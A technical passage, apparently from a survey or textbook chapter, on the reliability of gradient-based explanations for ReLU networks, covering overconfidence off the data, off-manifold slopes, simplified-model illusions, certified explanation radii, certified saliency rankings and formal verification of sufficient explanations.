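4. In that region the score of class $k$ is $f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k$, where $v_k$ is the gradient and $a_k$ a constant. If $k^*$ is the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$, its lead over every other class eventually grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
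5. The softmax function turns these leads into a probability for class $k^*$, which tends to 1:

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{-\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_l)\cdot x\;+\;a_l-a_{k^*}}}\;\longrightarrow\;1 .$$

The fourth step requires a single winning class. Ties occur only in a negligible set of directions unless two classes have exactly the same gradient throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

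The small loan-scoring network shows the rule and both kinds of exception. Suppose its score is the log-odds of approval. At $A=(0.60,\,0.39)$ the probability of approval is 65 percent. On the ray through $A$, the unit $h_2$ turns on at $\alpha=1.01$ and stays on. At $(6,\,3.9)$ the log-odds are $-11.8$, so the network rejects the applicant with more than 99.999 percent confidence. On the ray through $(2,-1)$, however, the two terms of the slope cancel and the score settles at 2. Where both units are off, the score is 0, so the probability stays at 50 percent at any distance.

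Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the lead still grows without limit. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from those points, every bump vanishes and the classes get equal probabilities. The gradient vanishes too, so a gradient explanation would fade along with the confidence, whereas in a ReLU network the gradient keeps its full size.

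*Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser, 2022) gives a test for whether a region extends to infinity. The test looks for a direction in which a point could move forever without violating any of the region's inequalities. If the network has fewer units than inputs, such a direction always exists, because some direction changes no pre-activation. In a network with 192 units and 784 input pixels, even the regions around ordinary digits are therefore unbounded, so unboundedness is not a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The paper's summary of the earlier theorem, that networks are overconfident in all unbounded regions, is too strong, because a region may extend to infinity only in directions that leave every score unchanged.

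### Confidence on noise and unfamiliar images

Pixels have a limited range, so a theorem about infinitely long rays does not directly cover images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the confidence of ReLU classifiers on images that had nothing to do with their task. Their noise images were smoothed random pixels or smoothed, shuffled pixels of training images. They also searched near each noise image, within 30 percent of the pixel range, for the version with the highest confidence. The average confidence in the predicted class was as follows:

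| Training images | Own test images | Unrelated images | Noise | Noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 82.1% (letters) | 46.3% | 100% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 80.0% (house numbers) | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 57.0% (house numbers) | 61.4% | 100% |

A classifier with no evidence favoring any class would give each one 10 percent, or 1 percent for CIFAR-100. Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, so low confidence is a partial warning, but how well it works depends on the task. A confidence threshold that accepts 95 percent of the digit network's own test images rejects all the plain noise but accepts 37 percent of the letters. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding threshold accepts 82 percent of the noise.

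Hein and colleagues also tried the construction from the proof, multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9 percent. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the results were no longer valid images, but after the researchers moved them back into the valid range, more than 98 percent still had a confidence above 95 percent on every dataset.

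As a remedy, they filled half of every training batch with noise and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on that noise, even on the noise image the search found to give the highest confidence. For CIFAR-10, this lowered confidence from 100 to 11 percent on noise found by the search and from 80 to 26 percent on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy. Confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was still 76 percent. These photographs resemble the training images much more than noise does, and they are closer to the unusual cases a reviewer is likely to meet. Multiplying the noise by a large enough factor still produced near-certain predictions, as the theorem implies.

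### A stable explanation with no data behind it

An application with the values $(1000,\,-5000)$ has a positive $x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$ below 1, so it lies in the same region as $A$. The gradient is $(1,0)$, as at $A$, and OpenBox returns the same linear function with the same two conditions. Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ attribute the whole score of 1,000 to $x_1$, which is exact because the path never leaves the region. The probability of approval equals 1 to more than 400 decimal places.

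Judged by its stability, this explanation is much better than the one at $A$. The nearest boundary is 1,000 away instead of 0.007, so neither noise nor carefully chosen small changes can alter the gradient. The explanation also agrees perfectly with the one at $A$, while the explanation at $B$ does not, even though $B$ is only 0.02 from $A$.

This is typical of distant inputs. In the last region on a ray, every pre-activation changes at a constant rate, so for almost every ray the distance to each remaining boundary eventually grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The explanation therefore becomes more stable as the input moves away from the training data.

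But the gradient, the constant and the activation pattern don't show where the training data lay. If all past applicants had values around 1, the network's score at $(1000,\,-5000)$ is a linear extrapolation far beyond the cases that determined the slope. The explanation correctly identifies $x_1$ as the reason for the score, but it can't show whether the training data support using $x_1$ this way.

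The distance from the input to the nearest past applicant would expose the problem, but counting the training cases in the region, as the Aletheia toolkit does, would not, because the region could hold thousands of applicants who all resemble the one at $A$. A reviewer therefore has to compare the input with the training data, separately from the explanation. The distance to the nearest boundary cannot replace that comparison, even at ordinary pixel values, because Hanin and Rolnick found similar distances for real digits and for random points with the same pixel statistics.

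### Slopes that the data leave free

The same problem can occur when a familiar input is changed in certain directions. Almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise, and researchers often picture natural images as lying on a thin, curved surface in pixel space, called the *data surface* or data manifold. Training examples on that surface show how the output should change along it, but not how the output should change as an input moves off it.

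Suppose that both numbers on the loan form derive from the same salary, so that $x_2=0.65\,x_1$ for every applicant. All the data then lie on a line, which passes through $A$. The function $g(x)=x_2-0.65\,x_1$ is zero on that line. For any number $\lambda$, define

$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+\lambda\,g(x),\qquad \nabla\tilde f(x)=\nabla f(x)+\lambda\,(-0.65,\,1).$$

The models $f$ and $\tilde f$ give every applicant the same score, so they have the same training error and the same test error. Their gradients at $A$ differ:

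| $\lambda$ | Gradient at $A$ | Change in score per unit of $x_1$ along the line |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $(1.65,\,-1)$ | 1 |
| $0$ | $(1,\,0)$ | 1 |
| $1$ | $(0.35,\,1)$ | 1 |

One of these three gradients implies that increasing $x_2$ lowers the score, another that it has no effect, and another that it raises the score. The applicant data cannot show which is correct, because $x_2$ never changes without $x_1$ also changing.

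The same argument works on a curved surface. If $g$ is zero everywhere on the surface, it doesn't change as you move along the surface. Its gradient there is therefore perpendicular to the surface, and adding $\lambda g$ changes the slope only in perpendicular directions. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that a smooth function on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space can have any smooth combination of slopes in the other $D-d$ directions. They also show that people can alter a model away from the data so that its explanations mislead while its predictions on the data stay the same.

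For an honestly trained network, the free slopes depend on the training procedure. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights of a first-layer unit by a combination of training inputs. If the data lie on a flat surface through the origin, the part of those weights perpendicular to the surface keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. This fits with how Anders and colleagues describe the perpendicular part of a gradient, as essentially random.

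### Whether gradients along the surface mean more

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that an attribution can be meaningful only if it points largely along the data surface. They split each attribution $E$ into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it, and measure

$$\frac{\lVert \text{part of } E \text{ along the surface}\rVert}{\lVert E\rVert},$$

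which is 1 for an attribution entirely along the surface and 0 for one perpendicular to it. A random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a $k$-dimensional surface among $d$ pixels.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, generated the digits so that the surface they lay on would be known exactly. Ten numbers determined each 1,024-pixel image, so a random vector would score 0.1, where the score is the fraction of a vector's length that lies along the surface. The gradient of an accurate classifier scored 0.31 on average, and gradient times input scored 0.40. A score of 0.31 puts the gradient at 72 degrees to the surface, so most of the gradient describes changes that would not produce a digit.

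They then asked people to compare attribution maps without telling them what the maps were. In 600 comparisons, participants judged the part along the surface more structured 580 times and never the perpendicular part. When participants compared two complete attributions of the same digit, they preferred the one with the higher score 315 times and the other 143 times. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better 217 times and that the gradient did 36 times.

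These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random vector along the surface looks structured, because it consists of plausible changes to a digit. The result of 580 to 0 therefore reflects the structure of digits more than the behavior of the classifier. Gradient times input has a similar advantage, since it multiplies the gradient by the picture and so tends to reproduce the object's outline.

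A test that doesn't rely on human judgement has the same weakness. It removes the pixels that a method ranks highest, trains a new network on what remains and measures the loss of accuracy. On the generated digits, a ranking based only on the data surface, with no information about the classifier, did better than every explanation method. A ranking can apparently score well by finding informative pixels, whether or not the original network used them. Bordt and colleagues therefore present alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

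An accurate classifier's gradient does not always align with the data surface. A classifier can provably have no test error while its gradient lies along the surface for almost half of the inputs and perpendicular to it for almost half. In ordinary training on the generated digits, alignment started at chance level, rose quickly, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline and raised the gradient's score from 0.31 to 0.68.

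Whether alignment is necessary depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose that approved applicants all have $x_2=0.1$ and rejected ones all have $x_2=0.9$, with any value of $x_1$. The data form two parallel lines, and the simplest model that separates them has a slope only in $x_2$. That slope is perpendicular to both lines, yet $x_2$ alone determines the decision. Bordt and colleagues would not count a perpendicular attribution as an explanation, even if it mattered greatly to the model. Their criterion suits a person who wants to see which realistic changes affect the score, but it is a poor guide for an overseer who needs to know what the model responds to.

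### Projecting an explanation onto the surface

Anders and colleagues propose discarding the perpendicular part. If the unit vectors $q_1,\dots,q_d$ span the directions along the surface at $x$, the projected gradient is

$$\hat\phi(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(q_i\cdot\nabla f(x)\big)\,q_i .$$

In the salary example, all three gradients at $A$ have the same projection, $(0.70,\,0.46)$, so the arbitrary choice of $\lambda$ no longer matters. In experiments on images, projected explanations were also less noisy and much harder to manipulate.

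The projection for $\lambda=0$ gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.46, although that model doesn't use $x_2$ in $A$'s region. The two features always move together in the data, so the projected explanation spreads the weight across both. It describes how the score changes from one realistic applicant to another, but not how an applicant's score would change if only $x_2$ changed.

The projection also requires knowing the surface, which nobody does for real photographs. For images of digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues approximated it by fitting a flat patch through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 has too few images for neighbours to be close, so they trained an autoencoder instead, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They describe approximating the surface for ImageNet as challenging and computationally demanding.

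Better generative models don't necessarily solve this. Bordt and colleagues note that the most realistic ones describe an image with nearly as many numbers as it has pixels, and on a surface with that many dimensions, even a random vector scores close to 1. Their estimate for CIFAR-10 used 144 dimensions, where a random vector would score about 0.22. The gradients in their user study averaged 0.27, so by this measure they were barely better aligned than a random vector.

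Projection doesn't apply to an off-distribution input. A point such as $(1000,\,-5000)$ isn't on the surface, so it has no directions along the surface to project onto. Projection would also remove slopes that matter for security, because deliberate changes that fool a classifier usually move the image off the surface.

### Explanations that leave the data themselves

Some attribution methods create off-distribution inputs even when the input they explain is ordinary. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP rely on can be unlike any real input, and so can the reference point of integrated gradients. In the salary example, LIME tests $A$ with the copies $(0.60,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.39)$, which no applicant could submit.

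*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that masking parts of a medical scan that don't matter for the diagnosis shifts the model's predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour is still visible. The attribution then wrongly counts the masked areas as evidence of disease.

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) concludes that an attribution should use only the real dataset and no artificial inputs. This avoids the bias but has the same drawback as projection. If two features always vary together, their separate effects can't be determined from real cases. Using only real data also excludes the inputs that matter to an overseer who wants to know how the model would treat a new kind of applicant.

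### Testing attributions on shifted data

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, compared attributions on familiar and unfamiliar images directly. The methods they tested rank the regions of a photograph by importance. The *insertion score* is the average probability of the predicted class as the regions appear in that order, and a higher score is better. The *deletion score* is the average as they disappear, and a lower score is better. With a collection of bird photographs as the familiar data, an existing method and their own version scored as follows:

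| | Familiar birds | Another bird collection | Objects other than animals | Distorted familiar birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, existing method | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.311 | 0.368 |
| Insertion, their method | 0.737 | 0.556 | 0.349 | 0.380 |
| Deletion, existing method | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Deletion, their method | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.017 |

Gupta and colleagues interpret the lower insertion scores as a severe loss of reliability. But the deletion scores also fell, and by that measure the explanations improved slightly. Both scores are averages of a probability, so both fall when the classifier is less confident, whatever the quality of the ranking. Dividing each score by the classifier's confidence in the complete image would help separate the two effects. The comparison is weak evidence of how much worse the rankings became. It is better evidence for Gupta and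 colleagues' own method, which takes the model's uncertainty into account and had higher insertion scores on the same images.

### Simplified models on new inputs

Another way to explain a network is to replace part of it with something simpler and study the replacement. This is common for Transformers, which are the networks behind language models and are not piecewise linear. The approach depends on the simplified model behaving like the original, and people usually check that on data similar to the training data.

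Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, also checked it on unfamiliar data. They trained small Transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict the correct closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. The trained models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 percent accurate on nesting deeper than they had seen.

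Researchers simplified a model by taking the vectors that determine which earlier positions it attends to and keeping only the directions in which they varied most. On familiar arrangements, four directions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, it often failed where the original succeeded. Even with eight directions, it made errors at nesting depths of 11 and 12, which the original often handled correctly. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

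A different simplification, which made the model attend only to the highest-scoring position, matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. So a simplified model that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar data may not match it on another.

The cause resembles the way training data leave a network's slopes unconstrained in directions that lead off the data surface. Familiar inputs reveal only the directions in which they vary, and a method that ranks directions by variation discards the rest. In the bracket models, the strongest directions recorded whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was usually enough for familiar sequences. The original model also used finer distinctions that varied less. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a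 network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two strongest directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions.

Friedman and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not reduce the match. The gap between languages was largest when they simplified a component that helps copy names from earlier in the code. Agreement on repeated names was then 75 percent for Java and as low as 61 percent for the other languages. The models were still small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole mechanism at once could produce larger errors.

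Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They focus on sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which describe a model's internal activations with a learned dictionary of directions. When they gradually rotated and rescaled the input distribution of a small ReLU network, its activations moved into directions that the dictionary covered poorly, and the reconstruction error rose steadily. Some of this error would remain with any dictionary of the same size. A better-aligned dictionary could remove the rest, which they prove grows roughly with the square of the distance between the dictionary's directions and those the activations occupy.

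Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new activations and then refits it. Explanations were scored by how much the output depends on the features they rank highest. For GPT-2 on prompts designed to provoke false statements, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.96. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. These results compare methods on unfamiliar text, so they don't show how much accuracy the explanations had lost compared with familiar text. Rotation alone removed the geometric mismatch but lowered the GPT-2 score to 0.44, so a good geometric fit does not guarantee a faithful explanation. The remedy also used about 2,000 activations from the new kind of input, which a reviewer with one unusual case does not have.

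## Training for wider regions and certifying an explanation

A reviewer with a single unusual case can't refit an explanation to new data, but can ask for a proof that the explanation holds under any change to the input up to a stated size. Such a proof can guarantee that the linear function stays the same, that the same features stay at the top of the ranking, or that the explanation correctly describes the model's behaviour. Researchers call explanations with any of these guarantees robust or certified, so the differences are easy to miss.

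### A radius within which no unit switches

Lee and colleagues guarantee that the linear function stays the same within a certain distance of the input. This is the distance to the nearest region boundary, which equals the smallest value of $|z_j|/\lVert\nabla z_j\rVert$ over all hidden units. One run of the network gives every pre-activation $z_j$, but the gradients take more computation because backpropagation, the standard method, needs a separate pass for each unit.

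Their shortcut freezes the on/off states at the input $x$, which makes every pre-activation a linear function of the input. They run the frozen network on an input of all zeros, then once for each coordinate with that coordinate set to 1 and the rest to 0. Subtracting the all-zeros result from each of the others gives the slopes of every unit. For the loan-scoring network at $A$, the pre-activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are $0$ and $-1$ for the input $(0,0)$, $1$ and $0$ for $(1,0)$, and $0$ and $0$ for $(0,1)$. The gradients are therefore $(1,0)$ for $h_1$ and $(1,1)$ for $h_2$. A 784-pixel image takes 785 runs, which a graphics processor can do in parallel.

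The radius limits the Euclidean length of a change, but a reviewer may prefer to limit the change in each feature separately. Lee and colleagues note that Croce and colleagues found a similar formula for this case, which divides $|z_j|$ by the sum of the absolute slopes. At $A$ this gives $0.01/2=0.005$, so the two numbers on the form can each move by up to 0.005 without changing the explanation.

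### Training for a larger radius

The direct approach is to reward the radius during training:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(x),y\big)-\lambda\,\min_j\frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert\nabla z_j(x)\rVert}\Big].$$

$\theta$ is the network's weights, $\mathcal L$ is the usual training loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the radius counts. This objective is hard to optimise because only the nearest boundary matters for each example, so most units receive no signal, and because the ratio can grow without limit as a gradient shrinks.

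Lee and colleagues simplify it by using a freedom in the weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the network's function unchanged. If no training input lies exactly on a boundary, they can therefore require $|z_j|\ge1$ for every unit and every training input. The radius is then at least the smallest value of $1/\lVert\nabla z_j\rVert$, so smaller gradients guarantee a larger radius. Replacing the strict requirement with a penalty, and averaging over all $N$ units, gives

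$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_j\Big(\lVert\nabla z_j(x)\rVert^2+C\max\big(0,\,1-|z_j(x)|\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The first penalty makes each unit's pre-activation change less as the input changes, and the second, weighted by $C$, pushes the pre-activation away from zero. This resembles a support vector machine, a classifier that keeps the widest possible margin between two classes, but here the margin separates an input from the edge of its region.

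For large inputs, they estimate the squared gradients from a random sample of input coordinates. On MNIST, sampling three coordinates gave about the same accuracy and radii as using all 784. A training step took 3 milliseconds with sampling, compared with 27 for the full penalty and 1.3 for ordinary training.

### How large the radii became

Lee and colleagues trained four-layer networks on MNIST and computed the radius for each of the 10,000 test images:

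| Network | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| With the penalty | 98% | 0.009 | 0.107 |
| With a stronger penalty | 97% | 0.030 | 0.435 |

The median grew about 15-fold with no visible loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold for one percentage point.

These gains are large, but the radii are still small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0006 doesn't cover a change of one grey level in one pixel, and a radius of 0.030 covers a change of only about seven levels. Changing every pixel by one level moves the image further than the largest radius in the second network. Two digits that differ in 100 fully lit pixels are a distance of 10 apart, over 300 times the best median. The certificate therefore covers some faint noise but no ordinary difference between two people's handwriting.

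The regions can extend much further than these radii. With the stronger penalty, the 10,000 test images fell into 8,523 linear regions, whereas with ordinary training each image had its own. Some regions contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7, so those images had identical gradients.

The method also worked on a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step) trained to recognise speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. The network's median radius rose from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at the same accuracy, and to 0.0012 when accuracy was one percentage point lower. Lee and colleagues tuned these networks on the test recordings, so the accuracy figures are probably slightly too high.

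Calculating the radii took too much computation for an 18-layer residual network trained on photographs with about 270,000 inputs each, so the researchers searched instead for image changes of up to 8 brightness levels that altered the gradient as much as possible. In the median case, the largest gradient change they found was only 6 percent smaller with the penalty than without it, at about the same accuracy. They measured this change in absolute terms, and the penalty favours small slopes, so part of the gain could come from shorter gradients rather than steadier ones. The large improvement on MNIST is therefore poor evidence of how much the penalty would help realistic image classifiers.

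### Certifying the ranking instead

A reader of a saliency map usually cares about which pixels stand out rather than the exact slopes. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, guarantee part of the ranking of pixels by saliency without requiring the input to stay in one linear region.

They start from SmoothGrad's noisy copies, but in each copy they replace the largest gradients (the top tenth, say) with 1 and the rest with 0. A pixel's score is its average over the copies, so a score of 0.8 means the pixel was in the top tenth in 80 percent of them.

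Such a score can't change quickly. Moving the image by a distance $\rho$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\rho$, and if the noise has a much larger standard deviation $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Levine and colleagues turn this into an exact bound. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A pixel with score $p$ is certain to stay ahead of a pixel with score $q$, under every change of length at most $\rho$, if

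$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ge q .$$

The factor of 2 is needed because the first score can fall while the second rises. With $\rho=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a pixel that scores 0.80 stays ahead of every pixel that scores 0.59 or less. This holds no matter how many times the gradient jumps at region boundaries, because the argument requires only that votes lie between 0 and 1.

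A counting argument extends this from pairs of pixels to the whole ranking. Suppose the 600th pixel is certain to stay ahead of the 1,400th. Then at least 600 of the top 1,000 pixels must stay in the top 1,000. If fewer stayed, there would be at least 401 newcomers, and at least one would come from below rank 1,400. But the original top 600 would all still outrank that newcomer, so they would be in the top 1,000 too, contradicting the assumption that fewer than 600 stayed. In general, the certificate for the top $K$ is the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th pixel is certain to stay ahead of the $(2K-i)$-th.

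The scores are estimates, so the certificate has to allow for sampling error in all of them at once. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values and the usual 50 noisy copies, the allowance at 95 percent confidence is 0.395 per score, so two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 before anything could be certified. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the allowance to 0.031 but requires computing 8,192 gradients for one explanation.

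They computed certificates for ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet photographs, using the top 20 percent of values and changes of length up to 0.03. The voting scores gave useful guarantees, while averages of the gradients' sizes gave almost none. For averages of squared gradients, the best certificate covered about 0.02 percent of the top values. Yet when the researchers attacked explanations on CIFAR-10, the squared version held up about as well as a close variant of the voting scores. A method without a certificate may still be stable, because the proof may be too weak to show it.

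The certified changes are again very small. Changing every colour value in such a photograph by one level moves it by 1.5, 50 times the certified distance. The changes of up to 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues used can move it by 12, or 400 times that distance.

### Stable maps that locate nothing

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual pixels, whereas a guarantee that at least 60 percent of the top pixels will stay doesn't identify which ones. The method labels each pixel "important" or "unimportant" in 100 noisy copies of the image, and certifies the label if it holds with probability above 75 percent. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, the certified distance is $0.15\times\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\approx0.10$.

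The method treats both the network and the explanation as black boxes, so the network doesn't have to be piecewise linear. Anani and colleagues applied it to twelve attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, including a 152-layer residual network and ViT-B/16, an image transformer.

The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels in ResNet-18 when computed at the pixel level. Layer-wise relevance propagation did much better, and RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks, did best. But the plain gradient was among the most stable methods when explanations were computed at the network's last spatial layer and then enlarged.

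Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and checked whether the pixels certified as important fell in the photograph of the class they were explaining. Despite its stability, the last-layer gradient did no better than chance. Its map was an almost constant grid pattern that depended little on the picture, so noise hardly changed it. The pixel-level gradient had almost no certified pixels, but most of them were in the right photograph.

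Tests of whether a map is right can disagree. Deleting the pixels that the last-layer gradient marked as important sharply lowered the classifier's confidence, which would normally be evidence that the map is right. Anani and colleagues suspect that confidence fell because deleting pixels in a grid pattern creates an artificial image that confuses the classifier, wherever the relevant object is.

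### Robust networks and gradients that resemble the image

Adversarially trained networks often have gradients in which a person can recognise the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a measure they call *alignment*:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla f(x)|}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert}.$$

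The alignment between an image $x$ and the gradient is large when they point in the same or opposite directions. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w\cdot x$, alignment equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, $|w\cdot x|/\lVert w\rVert$. Making such a classifier harder to fool therefore requires weights that look more like the images.

In a ReLU network, the difference between the two highest class scores is $w\cdot x+b$ within a region. If that linear function held all the way to the decision boundary, the distance would be

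$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}\;\le\;\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert}+\frac{|b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A robust network must therefore have either an aligned gradient or a large constant $b$, and the constant can weaken the link between robustness and resemblance.

Etmann and colleagues trained networks with increasingly strong penalties on the gradient of the loss. In sixteen MNIST networks, alignment rose with robustness until the median distance to the decision boundary reached about 2.4, then levelled off. At that point the typical size of $w\cdot x$ dropped from nearly the whole score difference to less than half of it, and the constants made up the rest. On ImageNet, the share of $w\cdot x$ instead grew with stronger penalties, from about 40 percent to almost all of the score difference, and median alignment kept rising.

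These results compare whole networks. Among individual ImageNet photographs classified by the same network, robustness and alignment were not visibly correlated. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from a clear map that a particular prediction is hard to change.

Resemblance is also weak evidence that an explanation is right. A black background pixel with the value 0 adds nothing to $x\cdot\nabla f$, even if the network relies on the absence of ink there. Alignment depends on how the images are encoded. Adding a constant to every pixel and adjusting the first-layer biases to cancel it, as in Kindermans and colleagues' experiment, changes the alignment but not the gradient or the predictions.

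They also found that the distance to the decision boundary predicted from the linear function correlated closely with the distance at which a strong attack changed the class, on both MNIST and ImageNet. Linear regions usually end well before the decision boundary, so the correlation is good evidence that gradients can be informative far outside the region where they are exact, though it doesn't guarantee anything about a single image.

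Making predictions robust does not necessarily make explanations robust. Levine and colleagues attacked the explanations of two MNIST networks and measured what share of the top-ranked quarter of pixels stayed in that quarter. The overlap was 57.3 percent for an ordinary network and 58.5 percent for an adversarially trained one. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 25 percent. When they trained a network on images altered to change the explanation instead of the class, the overlap exceeded 80 percent with a slight loss of accuracy.

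Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour did find that adversarial training made gradients much steadier. Their result may differ from that of Levine and colleagues because their changes to the images were smaller, averaging less than one grey level per pixel. Levine and colleagues allowed changes equivalent to almost 30 levels in every pixel of a digit.

### Proofs about the prediction itself

Formal verification methods define an explanation by the model's behaviour. A set of features $S$ is a *sufficient explanation* if the predicted class can't change as long as these features keep their values and every other feature moves by at most $\varepsilon$. It is *minimal* if removing any one feature from $S$ makes it insufficient.

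Suppose the bank approves applicants with scores above 0.5, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. At $A=(0.60,\,0.39)$, moving both features can lower the score to 0.47, so a sufficient explanation needs at least one of them. Either one is enough, because the score never falls below 0.55 with $x_2$ fixed or below 0.52 with $x_1$ fixed. The gradient at $A$ gives $x_2$ a weight of zero, but the proof covers both sides of the region boundary and shows that fixing $x_2$ is enough to guarantee approval.

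The example also shows that a minimal explanation need not be unique. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which starts with all features fixed and tries to release them one at a time. At $A$, the bank would report whichever feature it tried to release last. The order can also affect the size of the explanation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes between an explanation that has no removable features and one that has the fewest features possible.

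Within the size of change that each certificate covers, the methods guarantee the following:

| | Linear function unchanged | Ranking stable | Right about the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | Yes | Yes, for the plain gradient | Yes, for changes within the radius |
| Certified rankings and pixels | No | Partly, for the smoothed scores | No |
| Adversarial training and gradient penalties | No | No | No |
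| Sufficient explanation | No | No | Yes, on whether the class can change |

Checking whether a feature can be released requires a *verifier*, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. If a ReLU could be either on or off within the allowed changes, the verifier encloses it between two straight lines and calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's lead. A positive bound proves that the class can't change. Otherwise the verifier can recalculate the bound with "on" and "off" as separate cases, but each unit it splits this way can double the number of cases. LeCates and Wu (2026) note in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that current tools calculate with rounded numbers, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

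Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, save time by releasing many features together. Checking each feature separately would not show that the group is safe, because at $A$ either feature is safe to release alone, but not both together. For each rival class, they use a linear upper bound on its lead and add up the most that each released feature could contribute. If every total stays at or below zero, the whole group is safe. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, this took 7 seconds per image and left 322 features fixed, compared with 185 seconds and 338 features for the leading earlier method.

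They also explained a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. Released pixels could change by up to two brightness levels. One round released only 5 or 6 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds with tighter bounds released 476 in about half an hour per image. They report an average of 241 for the complete procedure. The method therefore kept more than half of the image fixed to guarantee the class against changes too small to see. Some of those fixed pixels may be irrelevant, because loose bounds can prevent the method from releasing them.

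In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) worked with a larger network that had seven layers, about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. At this size the verifier often runs out of time on a feature, and the standard procedure then keeps that feature in the explanation as if it mattered. On MNIST, with changes of up to a quarter of the pixel range, the standard explanation took four hours per image and contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier had not found a counterexample for any of those pixels.

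Their alternative labels such features "unknown" and lets them vary in later searches, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Averaged over only three images, it took 74 minutes per image and produced an explanation of 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 remained unknown. For one digit, the pixels with counterexamples showed a readable change in its shape, while the standard explanation covered much of the image. The network had been specially trained to make its robustness easier to verify. For the much larger ImageNet classifiers that Anani and colleagues tested, the available certificates cover only the stability of the map.

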